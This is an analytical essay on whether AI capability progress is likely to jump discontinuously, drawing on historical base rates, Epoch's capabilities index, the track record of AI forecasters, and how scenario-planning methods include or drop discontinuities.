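A technology's fame was a poor predictor of whether it had caused a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. The printing press produced no robust jump in the number of books, though the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. Neither of the AI trends jumped by ten years. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off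 the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Jumps were most common in product features, such as ship size, which people can push to extremes if they are willing to sacrifice something else. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The ship *Great Eastern*, for example, lost money for years and never filled its holds. A single AI benchmark score may resemble ship size because developers can train for it, while a broad measure of what AI can usefully do should be steadier.

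### Sempere's fifty technologies

AI Impacts (2019) found a large and robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends it studied, or 32%. This doesn't mean that a third of all technologies jump, because the group began with about ninety suggestions of possibly discontinuous change, many from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora, and then looked for good data on the promising ones. It treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. However, it studied some trends over short periods, so it may have missed earlier or later jumps.

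Sempere tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, usually starting with its Wikipedia article, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the plausible jumps big, which gives a base rate of 24% for big jumps. These 12 include aviation, nuclear technology, printing, radar and the transistor.

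This sample is fairer, but it relies on more subjective judgements. Sempere acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them, and Shah disputed several of the 12 in a reply. For example, even if petroleum use rose suddenly, people didn't necessarily become better at heating their homes just as suddenly. Mass production made cars much faster to build, but hardly anyone had been trying to speed up car production before. The type of transistor Sempere had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and the amount of computation a dollar could buy kept improving at almost the same rate when this transistor appeared.

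The two studies overlap enough for a rough check. A member of AI Impacts reported that the group had investigated seven of the 12 technologies for which Sempere listed a plausible big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three. If the same proportion held for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies would have had such a jump, compared with Sempere's guess of four. One technology in ten is therefore a reasonable rough estimate, although it could easily be wrong because it relies on a sample of seven.

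Sempere's list also mixes broad and narrow technologies. "Robotics" and "condoms" are one entry each, but robotics contains hundreds of inventions and so has many more chances to produce a jump. When Sempere divided the list into broad and narrow fields, big jumps were equally common in both, at 24%, while medium jumps were almost three times as common in the broad fields. A jump in one part of a broad field may also matter little. For example, a sudden improvement in how well AI reads cancer scans would not be a sign of an imminent take-off.

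### Many metrics for one event

Nobody can list every metric on which a technology could be measured, so the number of jumps depends partly on which metrics researchers pick. AI Impacts counted the 1919 flight once for passengers and once for military payloads. Four of its ten big events came from three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and researchers who left those trends out would have found fewer jumps. Grace therefore prefers to count events when giving totals, and to report jumps in trends only as a share of the trends examined.

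Choosing another metric can also make a famous jump disappear. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosions cheaper. One critic of this research thought hindsight can make almost anything look continuous, and preferred to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Progress in European ships, for example, may have been smooth in the records of European shipyards and still have completely surprised the Aztecs. That question is useful for planning a response, but the answer depends on how closely people were watching a technology as well as on its pace, and a base rate of surprises would be even harder to collect.

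### From a share of technologies to a chance for AI

The share of trends that jumped doesn't show how often jumps happen, because the trends cover different lengths of time. AI Impacts followed structure heights for thousands of years and chess programs for 34, but each counts as only one or a few trends in the 32%. Its average rate of large, robust jumps was 0.1% per trend per year. Sempere measured the wait for a big jump from 1750, or from the technology's beginnings if later, and left out printing, which jumped much earlier. Among technologies that had a big jump, the average wait was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance per year. He then made an adjustment for AI that he admitted was unprincipled, giving it a 30% chance of being a technology that has a large and robust jump and, if it is, a 2% chance per year of jumping.

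The table shows the chance of at least one jump in ten years at each of these rates. AI Impacts also found that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. The last row applies that rate to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has recently had about seven new records a year.

| Basis | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| All AI Impacts trends, 0.1% a year | 1% |
| AI Impacts trends that jumped at least once, 0.2% a year | 2% |
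| Sempere's adjusted figures for AI | 5% to 6% |
| Sempere's technologies that had a big jump, 1% a year | 10% |
| 1.4% per new data point, with seven a year | 63% |

The 63% is not a serious estimate, because many of the historical trends had decades or centuries between data points, which gave each point much more room to depart from the last. It does show how much an estimate from the same data can change with the denominator. The other rows differ tenfold, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether AI belongs with the technologies that jump, which is the question the base rate was supposed to help answer.

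Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but thought the chance of one just as AI reaches human level should be far lower. If jumps were equally likely at every stage, and the approach to human level made up a tenth of AI's development, the chance of a jump during that approach would be about 2.4%. He also argued, much as Christiano had, that decades of intense research have probably already uncovered many of the easy surprises. However, AI may not be comparable to earlier technologies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. If AI is already an outlier in speed, the record of technologies such as ships and bridges deserves less weight, though this doesn't by itself make a jump more likely.

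A prior of a few percent per decade seems about right for a large jump as AI Impacts defines it, but that definition fits AI poorly.

### Why a century is the wrong unit for AI

A hundred-year jump means a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, so a fast-moving technology has to improve much more than a slow one to qualify. The Epoch index was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Early in that period, progress was about 6 points a year. If OpenAI had released a model as good as Fable 5 the day after GPT-4, it would have been about six years ahead of trend, too little to count even as a moderate jump. In an exchange about Sempere's survey, one participant calculated that a secret project with 10,000 times the budget of the largest AI projects of the time would put computing power slightly less than four years ahead.

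Either event would have astonished the world. It is therefore not very reassuring that AI has never had a ten-year jump, and the historical base rates describe jumps far larger than it would take to overwhelm a safety plan. AI Impacts' formula still works for AI, but the results make more sense in months than in years.

### The Epoch index in 2026

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 86 days after Fable 5 came out, and Epoch gave it a score of 167. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached 165.8 by then, so GPT-6 Astra was 1.2 points above the trend, or about one month ahead. The lead is slightly smaller if the rate is 15 points a year, as an earlier Epoch analysis found.

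This surplus is well within the error. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a new estimate of that starting point could erase the surplus or triple it. Before Astra appeared, Epoch fitted a trend that gave a 90% chance that a new record at the start of September would fall between 162.0 and 170.8. Astra was an ordinary step on this index, although OpenAI presented it as a new generation of intelligence.

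The next record, set by Claude Fable 5.2, was less ordinary. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model scored 174. Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The table applies AI Impacts' formula to these two models and to o1-mini, one of the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

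| Model | Yearly rate before it | Expected score | Actual score | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 6 points | 131.4 | 136.6 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14 points | 165.8 | 167 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 14 points | 169.6 | 174 | 4 |

Fable 5.2 was about six points, or five months, ahead of the trend that Epoch fitted before Astra, right at the top of the 90% range. Even if the trend had not changed, about one new record in twenty would land that high. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

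At face value, the record rose by 11.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, about twice the earlier pace. METR's estimate of a similar speed-up at Anthropic makes chance a less likely explanation, but two new records are very little data for fitting a trend. If the next few models stay well above the old line, the likeliest explanation will be another trend break. If they fall back towards it, Fable 5.2's score will look like it was high by chance. In neither case would the rise be a discontinuity on the scale that worries Yudkowsky.

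### The trend break of 2024

The change around o1-mini has much better support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to only the early data, checked its predictions for the following months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. This is stricter than checking which curve best fits the past data, because a curve that matches every past fluctuation usually predicts badly.

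On three of the measures, including the Epoch index and METR's time horizon, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch's earlier analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, though the exact month matters less than the lasting change in slope. In Epoch's latest figures, reasoning models gain 14 points a year and the others gain 6.

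It is harder to say whether there was also a jump. On the index, o1-mini was eight to ten months ahead of the old rate, depending on whether we measure from the fitted line or the previous record, but its error interval reaches almost down to the old line. The pattern resembles Grace's superconductor case, in which a modest surprise was followed by much faster progress, though o1-mini was months ahead of the trend rather than a century. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so progress may have sped up gradually.

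The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not recently trained them for. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The break is well established in those fields, but how far it extends beyond them is still uncertain.

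### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing trend

Scores rose much more dramatically on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Anyone who saw only the first and last scores would probably call the rise a jump.

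AI Impacts' formula can't determine whether Astra's score was a jump, because it needs a yearly rate of progress from before the jump, and the benchmark was new. The March and July scores allow a rough trend, but with only two earlier points, the result depends on which curve a forecaster chooses. A straight line predicts about 40% for September, which would put Astra three months ahead of trend. An exponential predicts about 120%, which is impossible, and would put Astra below trend. An S-shaped logistic curve, a natural choice for a score that can't exceed 100%, predicts about 66%, which would put Astra almost exactly on trend.

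The test set-up also affects scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on the same benchmark, using software that manages the model's memory with features OpenAI designed. The 62.7% came from a standard set-up used for all models. The 37-point gap between the two scores appeared on a single day with a single model, so it doesn't reflect any progress. Comparing March's 0.5% with the 99.9% would therefore count the effect of different software as a gain in the model's ability.

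Revising a broad index can also change the measured gap between two models. On the day of Astra's release, Willison quoted the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index gave Astra the same score as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than a week later, after revising the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra was six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster looking for jumps should therefore recalculate older scores with the new version of an index before comparing models.

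Some of the achievements that look most like jumps can't be measured on a scale. The commentator Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A proof is either complete or not, and nobody had been charting how close AI was to this one. Zvi also reports that OpenAI has published the history of its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and has asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is only distantly related to proving theorems, but a shared record of it would at least let forecasters check whether later models depart from the trend.

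## Which way AI forecasts have erred

If forecasters expect too much continuity, fast progress should have surprised them more often than they expected. A few dozen forecasts now have known outcomes, and most of the errors in those about AI were underestimates. But people can underestimate progress for reasons unrelated to discontinuity, so the direction of the errors doesn't settle whether forecasters expect too much continuity.

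### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the predictions.

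In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Superforecasters had thought this very unlikely to happen so soon, and specialists had thought it only slightly more likely. Both groups also underestimated how well AI would score on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

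| What happened | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Better language models drove all four outcomes, so the outcomes were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures about 1 in 500. If a single advance had decided all four, the chances could have been as high as 2.3% and 8.6%. In that case, the specialists' errors might be bad luck, but the superforecasters would still look too cautious.

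The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not generally reluctant to expect technological change. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the specialists' was 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the specialists $3.50.

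Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so their success doesn't show that they would have predicted the AI results. It does suggest that forecasters who simply trust trends less will often do worse.

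Forecasters made an even larger error in an earlier contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts of the best benchmark scores on 30 June of each of the next four years. For 2022, the forecasters expected about 13% on MATH and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that he and the experts he had talked to also underestimated progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters were too low again in his contest for 2023, and experts were even further off. In the 2022 tournament, however, the specialists came closer than the superforecasters, so neither subject expertise nor forecasting skill has reliably produced better forecasts.

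### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to predict the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

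That is true of the score, but the test contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A reader of the article pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecast was too low, but such a small test can't show by how much. The superforecasters also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. A quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

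The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are more informative. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already within the range of the predictions, more than seven months before the end of the year.

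The experts predicted growth from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to 3.4 hours at the end of the year. This implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's original estimate from March 2025. METR's later estimate of 131 days would have given 5.8 hours. The experts may not have based their forecast on the original estimate.

The panel also estimated when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The superforecasters' median was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months after reaching the level they expected for the end of 2026, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. If it instead grew by the same number of hours each year, it would pass eight hours in the second half of 2028. The superforecasters' date fits linear growth better than exponential growth, and the experts' date is later than either projection.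 Such cautious dates are hard to explain as trust in the exponential trend, though some forecasters may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and medians from separate questions don't have to describe any one person's view.

### Forecasts that were accurate or too fast

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasts were fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that forecasts "consistently underestimate near-term progress" is therefore too strong.

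Epoch also called the forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, fairly close. The median forecast was 60%. Epoch first reported the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, so the forecast was 12.6 points too low. The errors still lean towards underestimation, but they are much smaller than in Steinhardt's contest. Forecasting over a short period helps, because an error in a growth rate compounds. If something doubles every four months and a forecaster expects seven, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and about 14 after three.

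*AI 2027* made the opposite error. Its early predictions were too fast, even though the scenario came with a detailed forecast of accelerating AI research. When the scenario's team graded its predictions for 2025, they found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later put the figure nearer 75%. An event two years into the scenario would arrive about 13 months late at 65%, and eight months late at 75%. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated in April 2026 that the automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace. The team was grading its own work, which calls for some caution, though it had little reason to invent a result that counted against it.

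This doesn't show that their probabilities were wrong, because a scenario doesn't assign any. After publication they moved their stated forecasts later, then earlier again in April 2026, when Lifland's median for the automated coder went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Unbiased forecasters should expect to revise in both directions.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, and a few of their predictions now have outcomes. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* praises the 352 experts in the 2016 survey, who correctly expected that AI would probably be writing high-school history essays in 2023. In one set of predictions, Asterisk found only one error, which was too optimistic. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds*. But in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, experts in another AI Impacts survey expected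 AI to be years away from writing history essays. They had seen six more years of progress and made a worse prediction, which looks more like noise in the answers than a steady bias.

### Why a moving date is not a resolved error

AI Impacts' surveys are better known for their forecasts of *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which machines can outperform people at every task. The median date moved from 2060 to 2047, and has since moved to 2042. High-level machine intelligence hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether 2042 is closer to the truth than 2060, though people often cite such shifts as proof that experts underestimated the pace of progress.

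Careful forecasters change their minds when they learn something. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance, then raises it to 40% after an impressive new model. The earlier forecast may have been reasonable on the evidence available, unless the forecaster could have predicted the increase. Someone who knows they will soon believe 40% should believe it already. A long run of revisions in the same direction would suggest this error, but two are too few, since even two coin tosses match half the time.

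A survey's median can also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Different researchers may answer each time, and Sarma and colleagues report that changes in wording can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. The move from 2047 to 2042 is smaller than that, and the earlier move is about that size. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for the full automation of labour moved by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. It's hard to believe that researchers learned so much more about the automation of labour than about machines outperforming people at every task. Movement across several forecasting methods is better evidence that opinion has changed, but it doesn't show which opinion was right.

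By contrast, Metaculus's median date for *weakly general AI*, an easier milestone than its main AGI question, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. That doesn't prove the earlier forecast was too early, because a median date can move later even if the forecaster's view of the yearly odds stays the same. If someone thinks an event has a 3% chance of happening each year, their median date is always about 23 years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without the event. It is better to compare the probabilities that the earlier and later forecasts gave for the event happening by the same fixed date, which forecasters can score once that date arrives.

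### Three reasons for underestimating progress

Many people underestimate compound growth because they imagine it continuing in a straight line, an error known as *exponential growth bias*. Forecasters who avoid this error can still predict progress that is too slow, either because they extrapolate from an older, slower exponential trend after growth has steepened or because they miss a jump. The table compares these mistakes for a time horizon of 60 minutes that has just doubled in seven months.

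| Mistake | Forecast after a year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a straight line when growth is exponential | 111 minutes | 197 minutes |
| Expecting the horizon to keep doubling every seven months when it starts doubling every four | 197 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Missing a threefold jump, after which the old rate continues | 197 minutes | 591 minutes |

Forecasters with exponential growth bias misread a trend that hasn't changed, and they can correct the error by extrapolating the trend properly. A shift to a steeper exponential is a trend break, and only a jump is a discontinuity in the strict sense. Researchers can tell the two apart if they measure often enough. On a logarithmic scale, the error from an outdated growth rate starts small and grows every month, while the error from a jump appears all at once and then stays the same.

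The panel's end-of-year forecast for METR's time horizon seems to extrapolate an old exponential, because it matches the growth rate from before the trend steepened. Its predicted dates for eight-hour tasks and its forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro look more like exponential growth bias. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the best models had each solved one problem in 15, or about 7%. The median expert expected 14% a year later and 33% four years after that, an almost steady gain of five to seven points a year.

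The error in forecasting the Olympiad gold medal is harder to classify. The forecasters made their predictions in 2022, two years before reasoning models sped up progress, so much of the error probably came from assuming the older growth rate. But they had no established trend in Olympiad results to extend. A medal also has a cutoff score, so winning one doesn't require a jump in ability. The outcome is evidence that forecasters missed a trend break, but only weak evidence that they missed a jump.

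Steinhardt's MATH result is the best candidate for a missed jump, because the score was far above what the forecasters thought possible within a year. But a single score a year later isn't enough to tell whether progress jumped or climbed steeply, or whether the forecasters missed a new method, a faster trend or the early part of an S-shaped curve.

Critics of continuity can therefore reasonably argue that forecasters adapt too slowly to trend breaks, but they have little evidence that forecasters neglect jumps. Some of the panel's forecasts would also have been better if the experts had trusted the measured trend more. Adding discontinuities to those forecasts could have made them more accurate, but only because a second error would have offset the first.

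### What Gloor missed

Forecasters can also predict AI's abilities fairly well and still be wrong about what people will do with them. Lukas Gloor's *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024) lists developments that he failed to foresee but that seemed obvious afterwards. He hadn't expected ChatGPT to make so many people take AI risk seriously, which made ambitious policies easier to propose. He also hadn't expected companies to connect early general-purpose AI to the internet and sell it widely. People had previously spent a lot of time discussing whether a superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer, a question that matters much less if its developers put it online themselves.

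Gloor compares these mistakes to one he made about Covid. He had expected countries with lockdowns to fare very differently from countries without them, but the difference was smaller because people who read about crowded hospitals stayed at home without being told to. In each case he had followed a narrow measure, such as infections or AI capabilities, and overlooked how people would respond to it. He calls the resulting forecasts "incongruent", such as one in which hospitals are overflowing and everyone still goes to restaurants.

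Forecasters can fail to think through the consequences of a change even when the change is gradual. Gloor suggests that some people missed the ChatGPT moment because they expected AI progress to be *more* sudden than it was. They didn't imagine a long period in which AI would be useful enough to sell but not powerful enough to transform the world. One participant in the discussion had given Christiano's gradual view a significant probability without working out what the years in between would look like, a mistake that no adjustment to the probability would have corrected.

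Almost anything can look foreseeable once it has happened, a problem Gloor raises himself. He thinks no one could reasonably have been expected to predict the current kind of language model before GPT-2, but that something like the ChatGPT moment became foreseeable between GPT-2 and GPT-3. A commenter was less sure about the ChatGPT moment, and thought that AI as good as ChatGPT could quite plausibly have appeared without causing a stir. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that even with hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. He adds that Ray Kurzweil, one of the few who did predict it, made other predictions so precise that it was hard to believe he had a sound method.

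Written records partly guard against hindsight. Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, replied to Gloor that he had expected something similar. In a 2015 paper with Roman Yampolskiy, he had argued that companies would have strong financial reasons to release AI systems rather than keep them contained. So at least one person foresaw the wide release of AI, and for sound reasons, but readers in 2015 may not have been able to tell this prediction from the others that turned out to be wrong. Gloor guesses that writing detailed scenarios would help people notice such consequences. Laboratory studies of scenario exercises can partly test this.

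### How much the record can show

Underestimates of AI progress are easier to find than overestimates because they show up sooner. If forecasters expect AI to reach a milestone in 2030 and it does so in 2025, they were clearly too slow, but if it won't get there until 2040, nobody can show the error until 2030 has passed. The same applies to record scores, which can only rise. GPT-5.2 had already shown the forecast for 2026 to be too low before the year began, but a forecast that was too high could not have been proved wrong until the year ended. Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid this problem. Steinhardt's contest and the forecasts for 2025 are therefore fairer tests than the Olympiad question, though their results differ on how much forecasters underestimated progress.

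People can also dispute whether a predicted outcome has occurred, even when it seems to have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now probably match superforecasters on a standard set of forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses superforecasters' results from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. A prediction of parity for this year could therefore be correct by the institute's definition but not by Good Judgment's.

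The short-term results also don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the 2022 tournament were more worried than superforecasters about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

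More questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which would hardly change anyone's opinion of either group.

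## How scenario studies choose their futures, and where continuity enters

Gloor hopes that writing detailed scenarios will help people notice what they have missed, but that depends on which scenarios they write. Nobody can describe every possible future, so scenario writers need a way to choose a few. In the *two-axis method*, they pick two uncertainties, give each two possible outcomes, and combine these into four futures. In *morphological analysis*, they combine many factors and discard the combinations that seem inconsistent. Other sets of scenarios start from generic patterns of change, such as growth or collapse. Both the two-axis method and morphological analysis can lead a group to leave out a discontinuity without deciding to, or to give one far more prominence than the evidence supports.

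### Four futures from two axes

A group that uses the two-axis method usually works through these steps:

1. Choose a question and a date, such as how AI will affect a country's jobs by 2035.
2. List the forces that could change the answer.
3. Score each force for its importance and for how uncertain its outcome is.
4. Take two forces that score highly on both, and give each one opposite ends.
5. Cross the two axes and write a story for each of the four corners.

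For example, one axis might run from slow to fast AI progress, and the other from control by a few companies to control by many. Each of the four stories then describes one combination, such as fast progress under a few companies. The method suits workshops because it is quick and people can keep four futures in mind.

A group can drop a jump in AI capability from its scenarios when it scores the forces. Suppose ten people rate how uncertain a jump is from 1 to 10. Eight think it almost certainly won't happen and give it a 2, while two think it could easily happen and give it a 9. The average of 3.4 hides this sharp disagreement, and the group instead picks a force such as the pace of regulation, which everyone rates at 7.

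The group can also leave out a jump when it names the ends of an axis. "Fast progress" could mean a jump or a rapid rise through every intermediate level. If the writers describe a rapid rise, none of the scenarios contains a jump, even though nobody argued against one.

The opposite error is just as easy. If the group chooses "jump" and "no jump" as the ends of an axis, two of its four stories will contain a jump, whatever the evidence. A reader could infer that a jump is as likely as not, although the history of technology suggests that the chance of a very large jump is closer to a few per cent per decade. A group that uses two axes therefore tends to include a jump in either none of its stories or half of them.

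### How a consistency check can remove every jump

Morphological analysis allows more factors and more than two values for each. Its users list the possible values, form every combination, and compare the values in pairs. If two values can't occur together, they remove every combination that contains both. They then write up a few of the remaining combinations.

Here is a small example with three factors, each with three possible values in 2032:

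- **AI capability** has stalled, continued on trend or jumped.
- **The best systems** belong to several companies, to one company or state, or to anyone who downloads them.
- **Governments** have kept light rules, taken emergency control or agreed an international treaty.

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, nine of which contain a jump. The group then asks how governments would respond to a jump and finds an objection to every answer.

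| Response to the jump | Objection | What the objection takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | No government would leave such a powerful system alone | Governments notice the jump and can act on it |
| Emergency control | Parliaments need years to pass laws of this kind | They would be no faster in an emergency |
| International treaty | Treaties take years to negotiate | Rival states would feel no new urgency |

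Each objection removes three combinations, one for each kind of ownership, so together they remove all nine combinations that contain a jump and leave eighteen. Suppose the group also decides that nobody could keep a monopoly if progress stalled, that no state would take emergency control of a stalled technology, and that no state could control systems anyone can download. This removes six more. Of the twelve left, four contain a stall and eight continue the trend.

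The objections to the jump can't all hold, though each sounds sensible on its own, because governments would have to respond somehow, even if only by doing nothing. The group has mistaken its inability to picture the response for proof that the jump can't happen. The objections also describe how governments behave in normal times, but in March 2020 the British Parliament passed an emergency law on Covid within a week of its introduction.

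The group could avoid this by asking whether each objection would still hold after the change. For example, a state can't control who uses a system that anyone can download, either before or after a jump. If the group rules out only this pair, 24 combinations remain, including eight with a jump. That is still too many scenarios for most readers, so the group has to choose among them and could still leave out all eight.

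Adding factors to make an analysis more thorough can make it leave out more discontinuities. Suppose people accept 95% of the pairs that involve continued progress but only 80% of those that involve a jump, because a jump is harder to picture alongside anything else. With three factors, each combination has two pairs that involve AI capability. If the judgements are independent, 90% of the combinations with continued progress pass both tests, compared with 64% of those with a jump. With six factors there are five such pairs, and the figures fall to 77% and 33%.

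In *The future shocks* (2005), van Notten and colleagues looked at past scenario studies and concluded that scenarios do not automatically help people consider discontinuity. They counted both abrupt breaks and slow processes that end in a transformed society as discontinuities. A study that overlooks the slow processes also has a gap in its coverage, even though they are not jumps.

### The British government's first set

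The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, used morphological analysis for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), published in April 2025, and described each step. It consulted more than 70 experts, who grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. GO-Science then chose two extreme outcomes for each of the five in 2030, which made 32 combinations. It called this an unrealistically binary simplification and restored the detail when it wrote the stories.

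Checking each outcome against the others reduced the 32 combinations to 13, and experts then voted for the most diverse and interesting. Thirteen candidates still allow 1,287 different sets of five, so the experts' preferences decided which futures readers would see. A vote for interesting futures can also favour dramatic ones, the opposite of continuity bias.

The scenarios still included radical change after the check. In this set, high capability meant an early form of AGI that improves itself and chooses its own goals. Experts thought this fitted best with control by large companies, weak safety and little international cooperation. But the final five scenarios included *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, in which developers release highly capable open-source models. A good check can therefore keep a combination that experts find less natural, as long as it is possible.

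GO-Science left the most extreme future out of its five scenarios. It treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In it, an AI repeatedly improves itself until it surpasses every human at every task. GO-Science thought policymakers might still test their plans against this shock. That is a reasonable way to treat an unlikely event with enormous consequences, but a busy department can easily use the five scenarios and skip the wildcards.

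GO-Science also assumed some continuity before it put its five scenarios together. It listed several developments that it considered fairly certain and treated them as background to all five. One was that the best models would keep getting more capable over the next few years, which turned out to be right. As a result, AI progress doesn't stop in any of the scenarios. Even in *AI Disappoints*, the most pessimistic about progress, AI still improves, but more slowly than many people expected.

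### From wildcard to scenario

GO-Science published the second set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June. It added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and replaced the pairs of extremes with scales from 1 to 5. It also sorted the scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues on its current trend or takes off, so readers can see that the trend might not hold.

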